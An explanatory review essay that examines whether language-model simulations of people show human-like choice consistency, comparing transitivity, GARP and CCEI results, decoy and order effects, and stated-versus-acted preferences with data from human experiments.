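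The models chose between gambles from earlier experiments on people. In one set of five, the chance of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed such sets in 1969 to elicit intransitive choices. Neighboring gambles have nearly the same chance of winning, so a person may take the larger prize each time. The difference in chances is harder to ignore between the first and last gambles, so the same person may prefer the last to the first, even though their earlier choices imply the opposite.

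The researchers presented every pair of gambles within each of five sets, in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. The formats differed in how the question stated the probability and the prize. Each trial began without a record of earlier choices, and the model could answer only with the number of a gamble. For each model, gamble set and format, the researchers pooled the answers across seeds and orders, which gave 20 answers per pair.

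Song and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the same data. One hypothesis was that the choice probabilities satisfied a form of transitivity, and the other allowed any probabilities. They treated a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) explains that tests typically assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. Bayes factors have an advantage over these tests, which a subject can pass because there were too few answers to detect a violation.

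Of 600 Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten for the random utility model and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Six of the 11 came from questions that gave the chance of winning as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign.

These passes were not guaranteed, since only 12 percent of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five options satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and only 5 percent satisfy the random utility model. But a model that chooses between the gambles at random, with equal probability, also satisfies both. So does a model that always chooses "Gamble 1", because when the two presentation orders are pooled, it chooses each gamble in a pair half the time. The pass rate alone therefore can't show whether a model has stable tastes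 or ignores the gambles.

The same three researchers, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, reached a much less favorable conclusion in a larger study, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026). They tested 20 models on the same kind of gambles, again in 30 combinations of gamble set and format. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples. Depending on the model, 9 to 30 of the 30 combinations satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. Almost none did when the researchers required choice probabilities of at least 0.75 or 0.9.

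Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. The 2025 study counted a violation only when there was substantial evidence for it, while the 2026 study counted any violation, however small. If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.51, that is a violation under the 2026 rule, but 20 answers per pair are too few to detect it. For a simulated person, such a small violation matters little in itself, though it suggests the model barely distinguishes the options.

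A change of settings can also produce a pass. In the 2026 study, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased the average number of combinations that satisfied the random utility model from 25.2 to 28.1. Higher temperatures push probabilities toward 1/2. At a temperature of 1, the commuter makes each circular choice with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Doubling the temperature replaces the odds with their square root, 2 to 1, so each probability falls to 2/3. The sum falls from 2.4 to exactly 2, and the commuter passes even though the underlying scores haven't changed.

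Showing the models their earlier choices made them less consistent. In a test with 12 of the models, the researchers listed each model's ten most recent choices before every new question. The average number of combinations satisfying weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number satisfying the random utility model fell from 26.4 to 16.7. Results also depended heavily on question order. Llama 2 13B Base satisfied the random utility model in all 30 combinations under one ordering and in none under another. A researcher who gives a persona a long questionnaire in one conversation can't assume that the earlier answers will make the later ones consistent.

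The models' circular choices somewhat resembled people's. Of 330 circular triples, 222 ran in the direction that Tversky's gambles were meant to provoke, where the models chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles and the better chance of winning between distant ones. The other 108 ran in the opposite direction. However, Song and colleagues report that the models violated transitivity far more often than people do on these gambles.

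### Reading utilities from inside the model

Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, connect random utility to the way a language model produces an answer. Before choosing its next word, the model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. If the logit of answer i is uᵢ and the temperature is τ, the probability of that answer is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

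This is the formula for the conditional logit, a standard random utility model in which the subject adds an independent random shock to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the logits as utilities. This interpretation can't fail within a single question, because any set of numbers has an order, so the test is whether the utilities in one question agree with those in another.

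They tested seven models whose logits they could read and five commercial ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They tested the commercial models mostly by asking them the same questions many times. The options were investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Six indices, each from 0 to 1, measured how well the choices satisfied an axiom.

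| Axiom | What the test requires | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the letters offered | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices from separate pairs fit one ranking | 0.857–1.000 |
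| Continuity | A gradual change from a worse portfolio to a better one passes a point of indifference | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

Eleven of the 12 models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Before computing these scores and those for monotonicity, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which removes a constant preference for the first or second option.

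The reflexivity scores show how strong that preference was. Offered the same portfolio twice, GPT-4o gave its favored letter an average probability of about 99.5 percent. Position also affected choices between different portfolios. Among the seven models with readable logits, it never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it decided 14 percent of choices that required a trade-off between the two and 42 percent of choices between portfolios the model valued about equally. Letting four of the smaller models reason before answering increased their position bias.

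### Irrelevant alternatives and simulated people

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing between the first two. A population can violate it even if each person's choices are consistent. In a standard example, half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The city adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, and the bus riders divide equally between the two. The odds of driving over taking the blue bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although nobody's tastes have changed. The conditional logit model rules out such a change in the odds, but random utility models in general do not.

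Buchanan and Foster's test avoids this problem because the added portfolio has a lower return and a higher risk than both of the originals. Nobody who likes returns and dislikes risk would choose it, so even a mixed population of such investors should split between the original two in the same proportions as before. A model whose answers reflect a mix of different rational investors therefore can't explain the failures.

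The failures can still be smaller than the scores suggest. A score of 0.122, the average for Gemma 4, means the odds change by a factor of about 15. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 and fell to 65 to 1, the model would still choose the same portfolio more than 98 percent of the time. If they started at 2 to 1, the same change could reverse the choice. This affects simulated market shares most when products compete closely, and companies often most want the results in those cases.

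An adviser should not be swayed by the order of the options or by a worthless extra one, but real people often are. In the decoy effect, for example, shoppers choose between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. When the shop adds a third camera that is slightly worse than the second and has a higher price, more of them choose the second. A simulation that never showed this effect could mislead a company deciding which products to display together.

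But Buchanan and Foster's results do not show that the models have a human decoy effect. A classic decoy is worse than one option but not clearly worse than the other, so it makes the first look better. Their added portfolio is worse than both, which gives a person no obvious reason to move toward either. Their index also measures how far the odds moved but not in which direction. To test whether a simulated shopper shares the human bias, a researcher would need to aim decoys at one product and check whether its share rises, and by how much, compared with real shoppers.

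In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) made this kind of comparison for status quo bias, the tendency to stick with a current arrangement. In one of their scenarios, participants chose between teaching jobs at two colleges. Some had no current job, and others imagined already working at one of the two. The bias appeared clearly in an experiment with 1,100 people. Simulated participants based on GPT-4 and GPT-5, given the real participants' demographic details and chat transcripts, reproduced it closely. These simulations would have lost points on a test that required the same choice under every description, because they shared the human bias.

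Order effects need the same comparison, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models are more sensitive to wording and order than people are. Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to estimate preferences without the effect of position. However, a simulated respondent in an ordinary survey sees each question once, in one order, so its answer includes any bias from that order. Researchers who plan to use those answers should therefore also report the transitivity score without averaging.

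## How consistent are real people, and what should a faithful simulation score?

Human consistency varies with the task and the people. The average CCEIs that Chen and colleagues collected from earlier budget experiments range from 0.81 to 0.99, with an overall average of 0.918. A simulation that scored 0.95 would be too consistent to match some of those samples and not consistent enough to match others.

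### Budget experiments

Only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP in one of the harder tests, an investment experiment that Ahn and co-authors published in 2014. In each of 50 rounds, participants divided a budget among three assets, each paying out in only one of three possible outcomes. They knew that one outcome had a probability of one-third, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two. The unknown probabilities do not seem to explain the failures. Dembo and colleagues compared these people with 168 others who made the same kind of choices knowing all three probabilities, and the two groups' scores had very similar distributions.

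A pass rate of 13 percent makes people look more erratic than they were, because fifty budgets contain 1,225 pairs and a single contradiction is enough to fail. Dembo and colleagues also calculated stricter versions of the CCEI, which can never exceed the ordinary one. On these, 68 percent of the 154 people scored above 0.9 and 83 percent above 0.8, so their ordinary CCEIs must have been at least as high.

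*GARP-EFM* reports an average CCEI of 0.870 for the same data, which is hard to reconcile with those shares. The average could be that low only if most people scored barely above 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7. Both analyses report 20 passes, so the pass rate is the safer benchmark.

People do much better on easier tests. In the sharing experiment that Andreoni and colleagues analyzed, 91 percent of participants satisfied GARP. Akgün and Gerasimou studied 336 knitters, and for 169 of them a single ranking of the five ponchos explained every choice.

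### Age, education and wealth in a Dutch panel

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) measured the consistency of 1,182 adults recruited from the CentERpanel, an online survey designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. This working paper became the 2014 article whose participants Kim and colleagues compared with GPT-4. Each person divided points between two accounts on 25 budgets, knowing that only one account would pay and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The average CCEI was 0.881.

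Older people scored 0.051 lower on average than young people, and women scored 0.024 lower than men. The gap was 0.033 between low- and high-income people and 0.026 between less and more educated people. When 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, did a similar task in a laboratory, they averaged 0.954, even though their 50 budgets made the test harder. A researcher who judged simulated Dutch pensioners by the Berkeley score would therefore expect too much consistency.

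The differences within groups were much larger than those between them. Silverman (2015), one of the paper's authors, presented these percentiles for the whole Dutch sample:

| 10th | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.676 | 0.808 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5's average of 0.998 on the standard risk task would put it level with the 75th percentile, although it faced different budgets.

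Households also had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the member who handled the finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency (CCEI) in the experiment, holding income, education, occupation and family structure constant. Adding the household's income from two earlier years barely changed the estimate. Choi and colleagues conclude that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions, which also affects how people manage money.

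The data show a correlation, so something else could explain both consistency and savings. But if inconsistent choices do make it harder to save, a bank that simulated its customers with perfectly consistent personas would leave out many of those who struggle to save.

### Are people's preferences circular?

Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment is the best-known evidence that people's preferences can be intransitive. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) explains that Tversky selected his participants with a preliminary test. Eighteen students chose between neighboring gambles in his set and between the first and last gambles. He kept the eight who usually chose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbors but the better chance of winning when they were the first and last. These eight then chose from every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, and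 Tversky concluded that five of them violated weak stochastic transitivity. He did not test the other ten further, so his result cannot show how common such violations are.

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's statistical test and found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity for only one of Tversky's eight participants. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected that someone whose ranking merely changes from day to day, such as an adviser who always meets a student near that day's classroom, can also violate weak stochastic transitivity.

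The three researchers therefore used the random utility inequality to reanalyze Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. The violation rate was roughly 5 percent, about what false alarms alone would produce if all the preferences were transitive.

Later work has reopened the question. Ranyard and colleagues review Bayesian analyses of four replications of Tversky's experiment. These analyses found strong evidence against the random utility inequality for about a quarter of participants. The disagreement is partly about how to interpret limited data. Six of Tversky's eight participants made circular choices, and for five of those six, a model that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and one that violates it both fit well. Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether the data ruled out transitive preferences, while the Bayesian analyses compared how well the data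 supported each hypothesis.

Most people therefore don't seem to have circular preferences, even when offered gambles designed to provoke them. A simulated person who clearly violates the random utility inequality is more suspicious than one who violates GARP somewhere in 50 budgets, because most people satisfy the inequality, while few get through 50 budgets without violating GARP.

### How reliable is one person's score?

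Comparing a digital twin's CCEI with that of the individual it is meant to copy is not very informative, because human scores are too unstable. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. They either tested people twice or split each person's choices into halves and scored each half. Their reliability coefficient estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. They call values below 0.5 poor and values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate.

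| Data | Reliability of CCEI | Reliability of Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch panel, split in half | 0.503 | 0.158 |
| Berkeley experiment, split in half | 0.256 | 0.442 |
| Ahn and co-authors' experiment, split in half | 0.408 | not available |
| Sharing money with a friend, five months apart | 0.511 | 0.526 |

Even perfect replicas of the people in the Dutch panel would have scores that correlate with the originals' scores only about as strongly as people's scores on one half of their choices correlate with their scores on the other half. So a low correlation between simulated twins and their originals could come from an unreliable measure rather than inaccurate twins.

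Reliability can be low because the measurements are noisy or because people differ too little to be told apart. Nitsch and colleagues favor the second explanation. In tests with at least 20 choices, repeated scores for the same person were fairly close. Letting 97 participants revise some of their choices raised neither consistency nor reliability. Across the datasets, the population average predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as that person's own earlier score did. Comparisons between groups remain useful, because the average score of a large group can be precise even when individual scores are not.

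The CCEI did even worse in a study of memory. Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021), in *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, showed 77 people a tilted cube, hid it for up to 30 seconds, and asked which of five other cubes was tilted most similarly. No option matched the original in both directions, so participants had to trade accuracy in one direction for accuracy in the other, as shoppers trade off two goods. Each person completed two blocks of 20 choices. The correlation between scores in the two blocks was −0.033 for the CCEI and 0.023 for the money pump index, but 0.303 for the Houtman-Maks index and 0.353 for the minimum cost index.

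The researchers suggest that the last two did better because they are less sensitive than the CCEI to a single extreme choice. But these participants were no more consistent than random choosers, probably because the cubes were too hard to tell apart, so the study is weak evidence about ordinary purchases. The Houtman-Maks index was also much less reliable than the CCEI in the Dutch panel. Since neither index is consistently better, a researcher comparing simulated and real people should report both.

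### What a violation or a perfect record implies

Violations count against a simulation only if it violates the axiom more often than the people it represents would, so even a perfect record counts against it if those people would not have one. The strength of the evidence depends on the human pass rate for the same task.

Suppose a researcher simulates participants in Ahn and co-authors' experiment, where 20 of 154 people passed. One simulated subject violating GARP is no cause for concern, since 87 percent of the real people did too. Even if 20 simulated subjects all violate it, that is fairly weak evidence that the simulation is unfaithful, because a faithful one would produce the same result about 6 percent of the time (0.87^20 ≈ 0.06).

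A faithful simulation would produce five passes in a row on this task only about once in 27,000 attempts, so five passes out of five are stronger evidence against a simulation than 20 failures out of 20. On the sharing task, only 9 percent of people violated GARP, so passes would be unremarkable, but a faithful simulation would produce three violations in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts. These calculations assume that the simulated subjects are independent draws from the right population. Five runs of one prompt may be closer to one person taking the test five times.

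The right score also depends on what the simulation is for. Suppose a shopper chooses brand A over brand B 70 percent of the time, with no predictable pattern. A twin that always chooses A will match 70 percent of her choices. A twin that chooses A at random 70 percent of the time will match only 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), even though it behaves more like her. The first twin is better for predicting her next purchase, even though it is more consistent than she is. But if a company simulates 1,000 such shoppers to estimate market shares, twins of the first kind give brand A the whole market, while twins of the second kind give it the correct 70 percent.

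### Comparing whole distributions

When the aim is to reproduce behavior, the researcher should compare the full distribution of simulated scores with the human distribution, using the same budgets and the same number of choices. Matching the average is not enough, because a simulation could match the Dutch average by giving every persona a CCEI of 0.881. It would then have no perfectly consistent people and nobody below 0.8, while the real panel had many of both.

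The size of violations matters as well as their number, and counting circles measures it poorly. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with two people and 102 options numbered from 0 to 101. Both people prefer the higher number in every pair but one. The first prefers 0 to 2, and the second prefers 0 to 101. The first person's preferences contain one circle of three options, while the second's contain 100, because every number from 1 to 100 forms a circle with 0 and 101. Yet reversing a single preference would make either person transitive, so the number of preferences that would have to change is a better measure.

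Two groups with the same scores can also make different kinds of mistakes. Choi and colleagues tested for one kind using two accounts that were equally likely to pay, so a person had no reason to favor either. For each real choice, they added an imaginary one with the two accounts' prices and amounts both swapped, then calculated the CCEI for all 50 choices together. Someone who always puts everything into the first account satisfies GARP on the real choices but badly contradicts the mirrored ones. Putting less into an account when it is the cheaper one also contradicts the mirrored choices. With these choices included, the panel's average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

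A language model that divided its points in proportion to what each point buys would score 1 with or without the mirrored choices, because the rule treats both accounts alike. Adding errors to the rule might lower its ordinary score to 0.881, but the researcher could still check whether the combined score fell as far as 0.733.

Another way to compare kinds of mistakes is to use the models that Akgün and Gerasimou tested. Suppose a person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, but picks x when all three are available. No single ranking can explain these choices, but a two-step procedure can. The person first discards z whenever y is available, then picks the highest remaining option in the ranking z, x, y. Models based on such shortlists or on limited attention accounted for nearly all the inconsistent people in their data. If real shoppers' inconsistencies fit a shortlist model and simulated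 shoppers' do not, the two groups may respond differently when a shop adds a product. But several versions of a model often fit the same person, as Akgün and Gerasimou show, so the comparison works better for groups than for individuals.

A simulation of the public should also match which people are inconsistent, producing more violations from some personas than from others. In *Measurements of Rationality*, Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017) gave 209 people choices between apartments, or between unnamed options with the same ratings. People were more likely to choose transitively if they said they enjoyed hard thinking, or if they did well on puzzles where the obvious answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that their personas had no detectable effect on the CCEI, so those simulations would not reproduce the Dutch age gap, whatever their average score.

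Detecting such gaps takes a fairly large sample. If simulated scores varied as much as those in the Dutch panel, a researcher would need about 120 personas per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the age gap of 0.051. The gap of 0.024 between men and women would require about 540 per group.

### Matching the rate by adding noise

A researcher could make a simulation look human by adding random errors. They could start with a perfectly consistent model and raise the temperature or alter some answers until exactly 13 percent of simulated subjects satisfied GARP. The pass rate would then be right even if the errors had nothing to do with why people are inconsistent.

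Choi and colleagues give three reasons why people might violate GARP. They may miscalculate or click on the wrong point. They may simplify a difficult problem or react to how it is presented. Or their tastes may depend on something that changes between choices and that the experimenter does not observe. Random errors most closely resemble the first, but Nitsch and colleagues found that revising choices did not improve consistency, which suggests that slips are not the main cause.

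The wider comparison would reveal some kinds of added noise. One large error in 25 answers could produce the same pass rate as a small error in every answer, but it would usually cause a much larger violation. Noise that affects every persona equally would not reproduce the differences by age or education. It would also tend to reverse choices between similar options more often than choices between very different ones, whereas Tversky's participants reversed their preference between the first and last gambles, which were the furthest apart.

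With enough effort, a researcher could adjust the noise to match all of these patterns. A better test is to fit the noise on one task and keep it fixed when the task changes. For example, the researcher could match human scores under the standard wording of the prices, then switch to the rewording that lowered GPT-3.5's scores much more than people's. Noise fitted to the first wording would not correct that difference, because the model would still react to the new wording differently than people do.

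Passing this test would still not prove that the simulation makes mistakes for the same reasons people do. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, the patients' choices varied more than usual without becoming circular, so people can be very inconsistent in only one way. For a company that wants to forecast sales, a difference in causes matters only if it changes what the simulated customers buy. The researcher should therefore vary the conditions the company expects to change, such as prices, the product range or the wording of an offer, and check whether simulated customers become more or less consistent when real customers do.

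## Does a simulated person act on the preferences it states?

In a budget test, a subject answers the same kind of question 25 or 50 times, but many simulations involve more than one kind of task. A company might survey simulated customers about a product and then have them shop, or a social scientist might ask simulated voters for their opinions and then let them argue. Such a study makes sense only if what the simulated people do follows from what they said. A perfect CCEI or a transitive ranking can't establish this, because each comes from answers to a single task.

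### Agents that take a survey and then talk

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested the link between stated preferences and behavior in simulated Americans. Each agent's persona specified an age group, gender, region, type of neighborhood and level of education, and some agents were also told to favor or oppose a position. The agent first rated a statement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), and this rating served as its preference. The nine statements ranged from "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" to "Taxes help to meet the needs of society." The agent then answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people sway it, and the number of yeses was its openness score.

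Next, the researchers paired agents with many combinations of scores and had them discuss the statement for up to five turns each. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated how much the two agreed, again from 1 to 5. The conversation prompt contained the persona but not the survey answers, so an agent could be consistent only if its persona led to the same opinion twice.

The researchers drew six expectations from theories of human behavior and tested them on nine small open models (at most 12 billion parameters) from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

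| Expectation | Result for Gemma 3 12B | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls as preferences diverge | It fell from 3.76 for identical ratings to 1.90 for opposite ones | 5 of 9 |
| Instructions to hold a firm view raise agreement between like-minded agents and lower it between opponents | It rose by 0.48 between like-minded agents and by 0.20 between opponents | 1 of 9 |
| A shared dislike produces as much agreement as a shared liking | Shared dislike averaged 2.6 and shared liking 4.8 | 0 of 9 |
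| The topic makes no difference when preferences match | Agreement varied by up to 0.71 between topics | 0 of 9 |
| Pairs with higher openness agree more | They did | 7 of 9 |
| Among opponents, the least open pairs agree least | They agreed most | 1 of 9 |

Mooney and colleagues conclude that the agents look human in broad trends but don't behave as their own survey answers imply.

### How secure are the six tests?

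Some of these failures may come from the model that judged the conversations. In one sample dialogue, both agents had given the lowest rating to the statement that spring is better than fall. The first said that fall is best, and the second replied "Absolutely not" and complained that spring is muddy. They held the same view, yet the judge rated their agreement 2 out of 5 on every turn. In another dialogue, both agents argued that immigration harms the country, and the judge's final rating was 1, complete disagreement.

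The conversation format probably encourages this error, because each conversation opens with a yes-or-no question, such as whether spring is better than fall. Two agents who dislike spring both answer no, and the second no can look like a rejection of the first agent's answer. Two agents who like spring both answer yes, which looks like agreement. The judge is given at most the last three statements from each agent, so it may not have the opening question. The error could account for much of the difference between 2.6 and 4.8, and for part of the topic effect, which was strongest for shared dislikes. The judge doesn't always make it, since it gave a 5 to two agents who both preferred mountains to beaches. Human readers would need to rate a sample of the conversations to find out how common the error is.

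The openness score has a simpler flaw. It counts every yes, but a yes means that the agent is easily swayed for seven of the nine questions and that it stands firm for the other two. A completely stubborn agent therefore scores 2, and an agent that says yes to everything scores 9, even though its answers conflict. This matters most for the last test in the table, which depends on the agents with the lowest scores.

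The human theories are also a less secure standard than the pass rates suggest, because no people took part in the study. Mooney and colleagues support the claim that the topic shouldn't matter by citing the similarity-attraction paradigm, a theory about why people like others who share their attitudes. But liking someone is different from agreeing with them in conversation. Two people who both strongly oppose free healthcare may have different reasons that could come out in discussion, while two Pepsi drinkers have little to disagree about. The expectation that firm views push opponents apart rests partly on a 1979 experiment in which people read evidence about the death penalty, but strangers who talk to each other may look for common ground instead.

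The test of shared dislikes is also too strict. It required two agents who both rated a statement 1 to agree significantly more than two who rated it 4 and 5, so a model would fail if both pairs agreed completely.

A more direct test would compare each agent's survey rating with the position it takes in its first turn, before its partner can influence it. This test would not require a theory of persuasion or a judgment about whether two speakers agree.

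### Two ways to ask what a hotel is worth

A simulated person can contradict itself even when a researcher asks about the same preference in two ways. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) briefly described a person's priorities to six models (for example, a traveler who mainly wants a low fare) and asked them to judge in dollars how much that person would value various flights, apartments or hotels.

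Their main test measures how much better one offer is than another in two ways, first from the model's valuation of each offer and then from its direct comparison of the two. Suppose a model says that the person would pay at most $180 for hotel X and $260 for hotel Y. The hotels charge $100 and $150. Hotel X is then worth $80 more than it costs and hotel Y $110 more, so Y is the better deal by $30. In a separate prompt, the researcher shows the model both offers and asks how much Y's price would have to change to make them equally attractive. A consistent model would add $30. If it subtracts $20 instead, its direct answer makes X the better deal by $20, and the two results differ by $50, or 40 percent of the average listed price.

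The test assumes that an extra dollar matters equally at every price. That is reasonable for a modest airfare but less so for an apartment at $3,400 a month, which may strain the person's budget.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and compared the average answers. The two methods' results differed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88 percent of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. In 2 to 13 percent, the results clearly favored opposite offers.

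For each person and kind of product, the researchers also looked for the single set of dollar values that best fitted all the answers. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 percent of the average price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45 percent for hotels. The hotel questions were unusual in including a half-star room at $1,000 a night. The hotel fit also had only three values to match 23 average answers, compared with about 20 values for 38 answers in the other two domains, so it could match them less closely. But the fitting does not fully explain the large hotel errors, because direct comparisons of the two methods also showed the largest gaps for hotels. I would call the inconsistency for flights and apartments real but modest.

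Simulating a different person each time would not alone explain the results, although a model might do this because a short description could fit many people. If the same mix of people answered every question, the average difference between their values for two hotels would equal the difference between the hotels' average values.

Ford and colleagues also compared a direct judgment between two offers with the sum of several smaller steps between them. Across the six models, the average error ranged from 0.5 to 8.3 percent of the price with two steps, and from 10.5 to 36.2 percent with 16 steps. Small errors can accumulate, since a $2 error in the same direction at each of 16 steps adds up to $32.

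A company that wants to know what an extra hotel star is worth could ask simulated guests for the most they would pay for each hotel and subtract one answer from the other, or ask them directly how much more they would pay for the extra star. Given these results, the two estimates might diverge widely. The test can't show which is closer to what real guests would pay. Ford and colleagues note that how much people say they would pay also depends on the wording of the question, and they propose asking people the same questions.

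### Stated principles and specific choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles models state with the choices they make in particular situations. They asked the models 23 general questions, each in ten phrasings, and followed each question with scenarios where the model could choose for or against the principle. They measured deviation as the change in how often the model favors the principle. If a model endorses it in 90 percent of general answers and follows it in 53 percent of scenarios, the deviation is 0.37. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84 percent of the general questions.

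Most of this work tests the model itself, but in a few scenarios the model plays a person. GPT-4.1 stated that people put looks ahead of money when choosing a partner. Playing Peter, it chose the more attractive of two women, and playing Kate, it chose the richer of two men. The measure counts Kate's choice as a deviation from the stated preference, but the two need not contradict each other, because Kate's preferences may differ from those of people in general. If men and women differ on average, a faithful simulation should reproduce that difference. The model may be exaggerating a stereotype, but only data on real choices could show that.

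The size of the gap also depends on whether the model may decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings of the values correlated at about 0.2. When the researchers let it answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions and excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Allowing such answers in the dilemmas as well pushed the correlation close to zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained. Forcing a choice can therefore make a model seem to contradict itself when it had no clear preference.

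### Personality and behavior

A researcher can check a persona with a personality questionnaire, for example by describing someone as agreeable and seeing whether the model's answers match. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such answers also predict behavior. Twelve instruction-tuned models answered questionnaires on self-control and on five broad traits, including openness and agreeableness, and then did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and the tendency to give in to someone else's opinion.

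Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, matching the human direction in 82 percent of cases.

These figures come from repeated runs of each model with different default prompts, temperatures and random seeds, so they do not compare simulated people with different personalities. Instruction-tuned models also describe themselves fairly consistently, which leaves little variation that could predict behavior. The link between self-description and behavior would therefore probably be weak even if a larger change in personality did affect behavior.

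A second experiment, more relevant to simulation, avoids this problem by using prompts to change the model's personality. Prompts describing an agreeable person sharply raised the models' self-reported agreeableness, but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how often the models gave up their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Prompts describing a self-controlled person raised self-reported self-control but had no detectable effect on risk-taking in a card game. Someone surveying these simulated people would conclude that they differed, although they behaved much the same.

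Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, instead used the trust game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to a partner. The researcher triples that amount, and the partner chooses how much to return. The team asked three models how much people with various traits would send, then had each model play 50 personas with those traits. The median correlation between the predicted and actual order of the persona groups, ranked by amount sent, was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. All three models greatly overestimated how much a persona's openness would affect the amount it sent.

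Reminding a model of its own predictions before it played helped both Llama models but not Gemma. When the researchers supplied altered predictions instead, their correlation with the personas' behavior ranged from −0.14 to 0.40. A researcher who knows from human data that older people send more money may therefore be unable to correct a simulation just by telling the model so.

### People don't always do what they say

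People's statements and actions differ too, so a simulated person who always acted as they said they would would be unusual. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that people's answers about a hypothetical moral problem match their real behavior less closely when the description includes less context. It also cites several studies in which professional ethicists behaved no more ethically than comparison groups.

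A sales forecast could be seriously wrong if simulated customers always do what they say they will. Suppose 600 of 1,000 real customers say they will buy a product. If 30 percent of those 600 buy it, along with 5 percent of the other 400, the company sells 200 units. A simulation whose customers matched the survey answers exactly and always acted on them would predict 600.

A model that matches people at one stage of reasoning may not match them at the next. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, models resembled people at some stages but differed systematically from them on consequential decisions. Researchers who want to simulate both a survey and the behavior that follows it therefore need to know how strongly the two are related in people.

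Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?*, use that relationship as the standard. Their benchmark contains 30 tests based on 15 studies of people, and half of the tests check relationships such as the one between security attitudes and intended behavior. If the correlation in people is 0.45, a simulation with a correlation of either 0.30 or 0.60 scores 70 out of 100, because both differ from the human correlation by 0.15. The benchmark therefore penalizes too much consistency as well as too little.

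The 12 models averaged between 50 and 64 across all 30 tests. These averages are harder to interpret because the 11 behavior tests use a different formula, which rewards large effects rather than accurate ones. If people disclosed information 1.4 times as often in one condition as in another, a simulation that reproduced this ratio exactly would score only 54.

The individual behavior tests are still informative because several are based on human choices that look inconsistent. In one of the original studies, people disclosed more sensitive information when they could explicitly control which answers would be published. In another, people given an anonymous $10 gift card tended to keep it when offered a trackable $12 one, while people who started with the trackable card tended to keep that.

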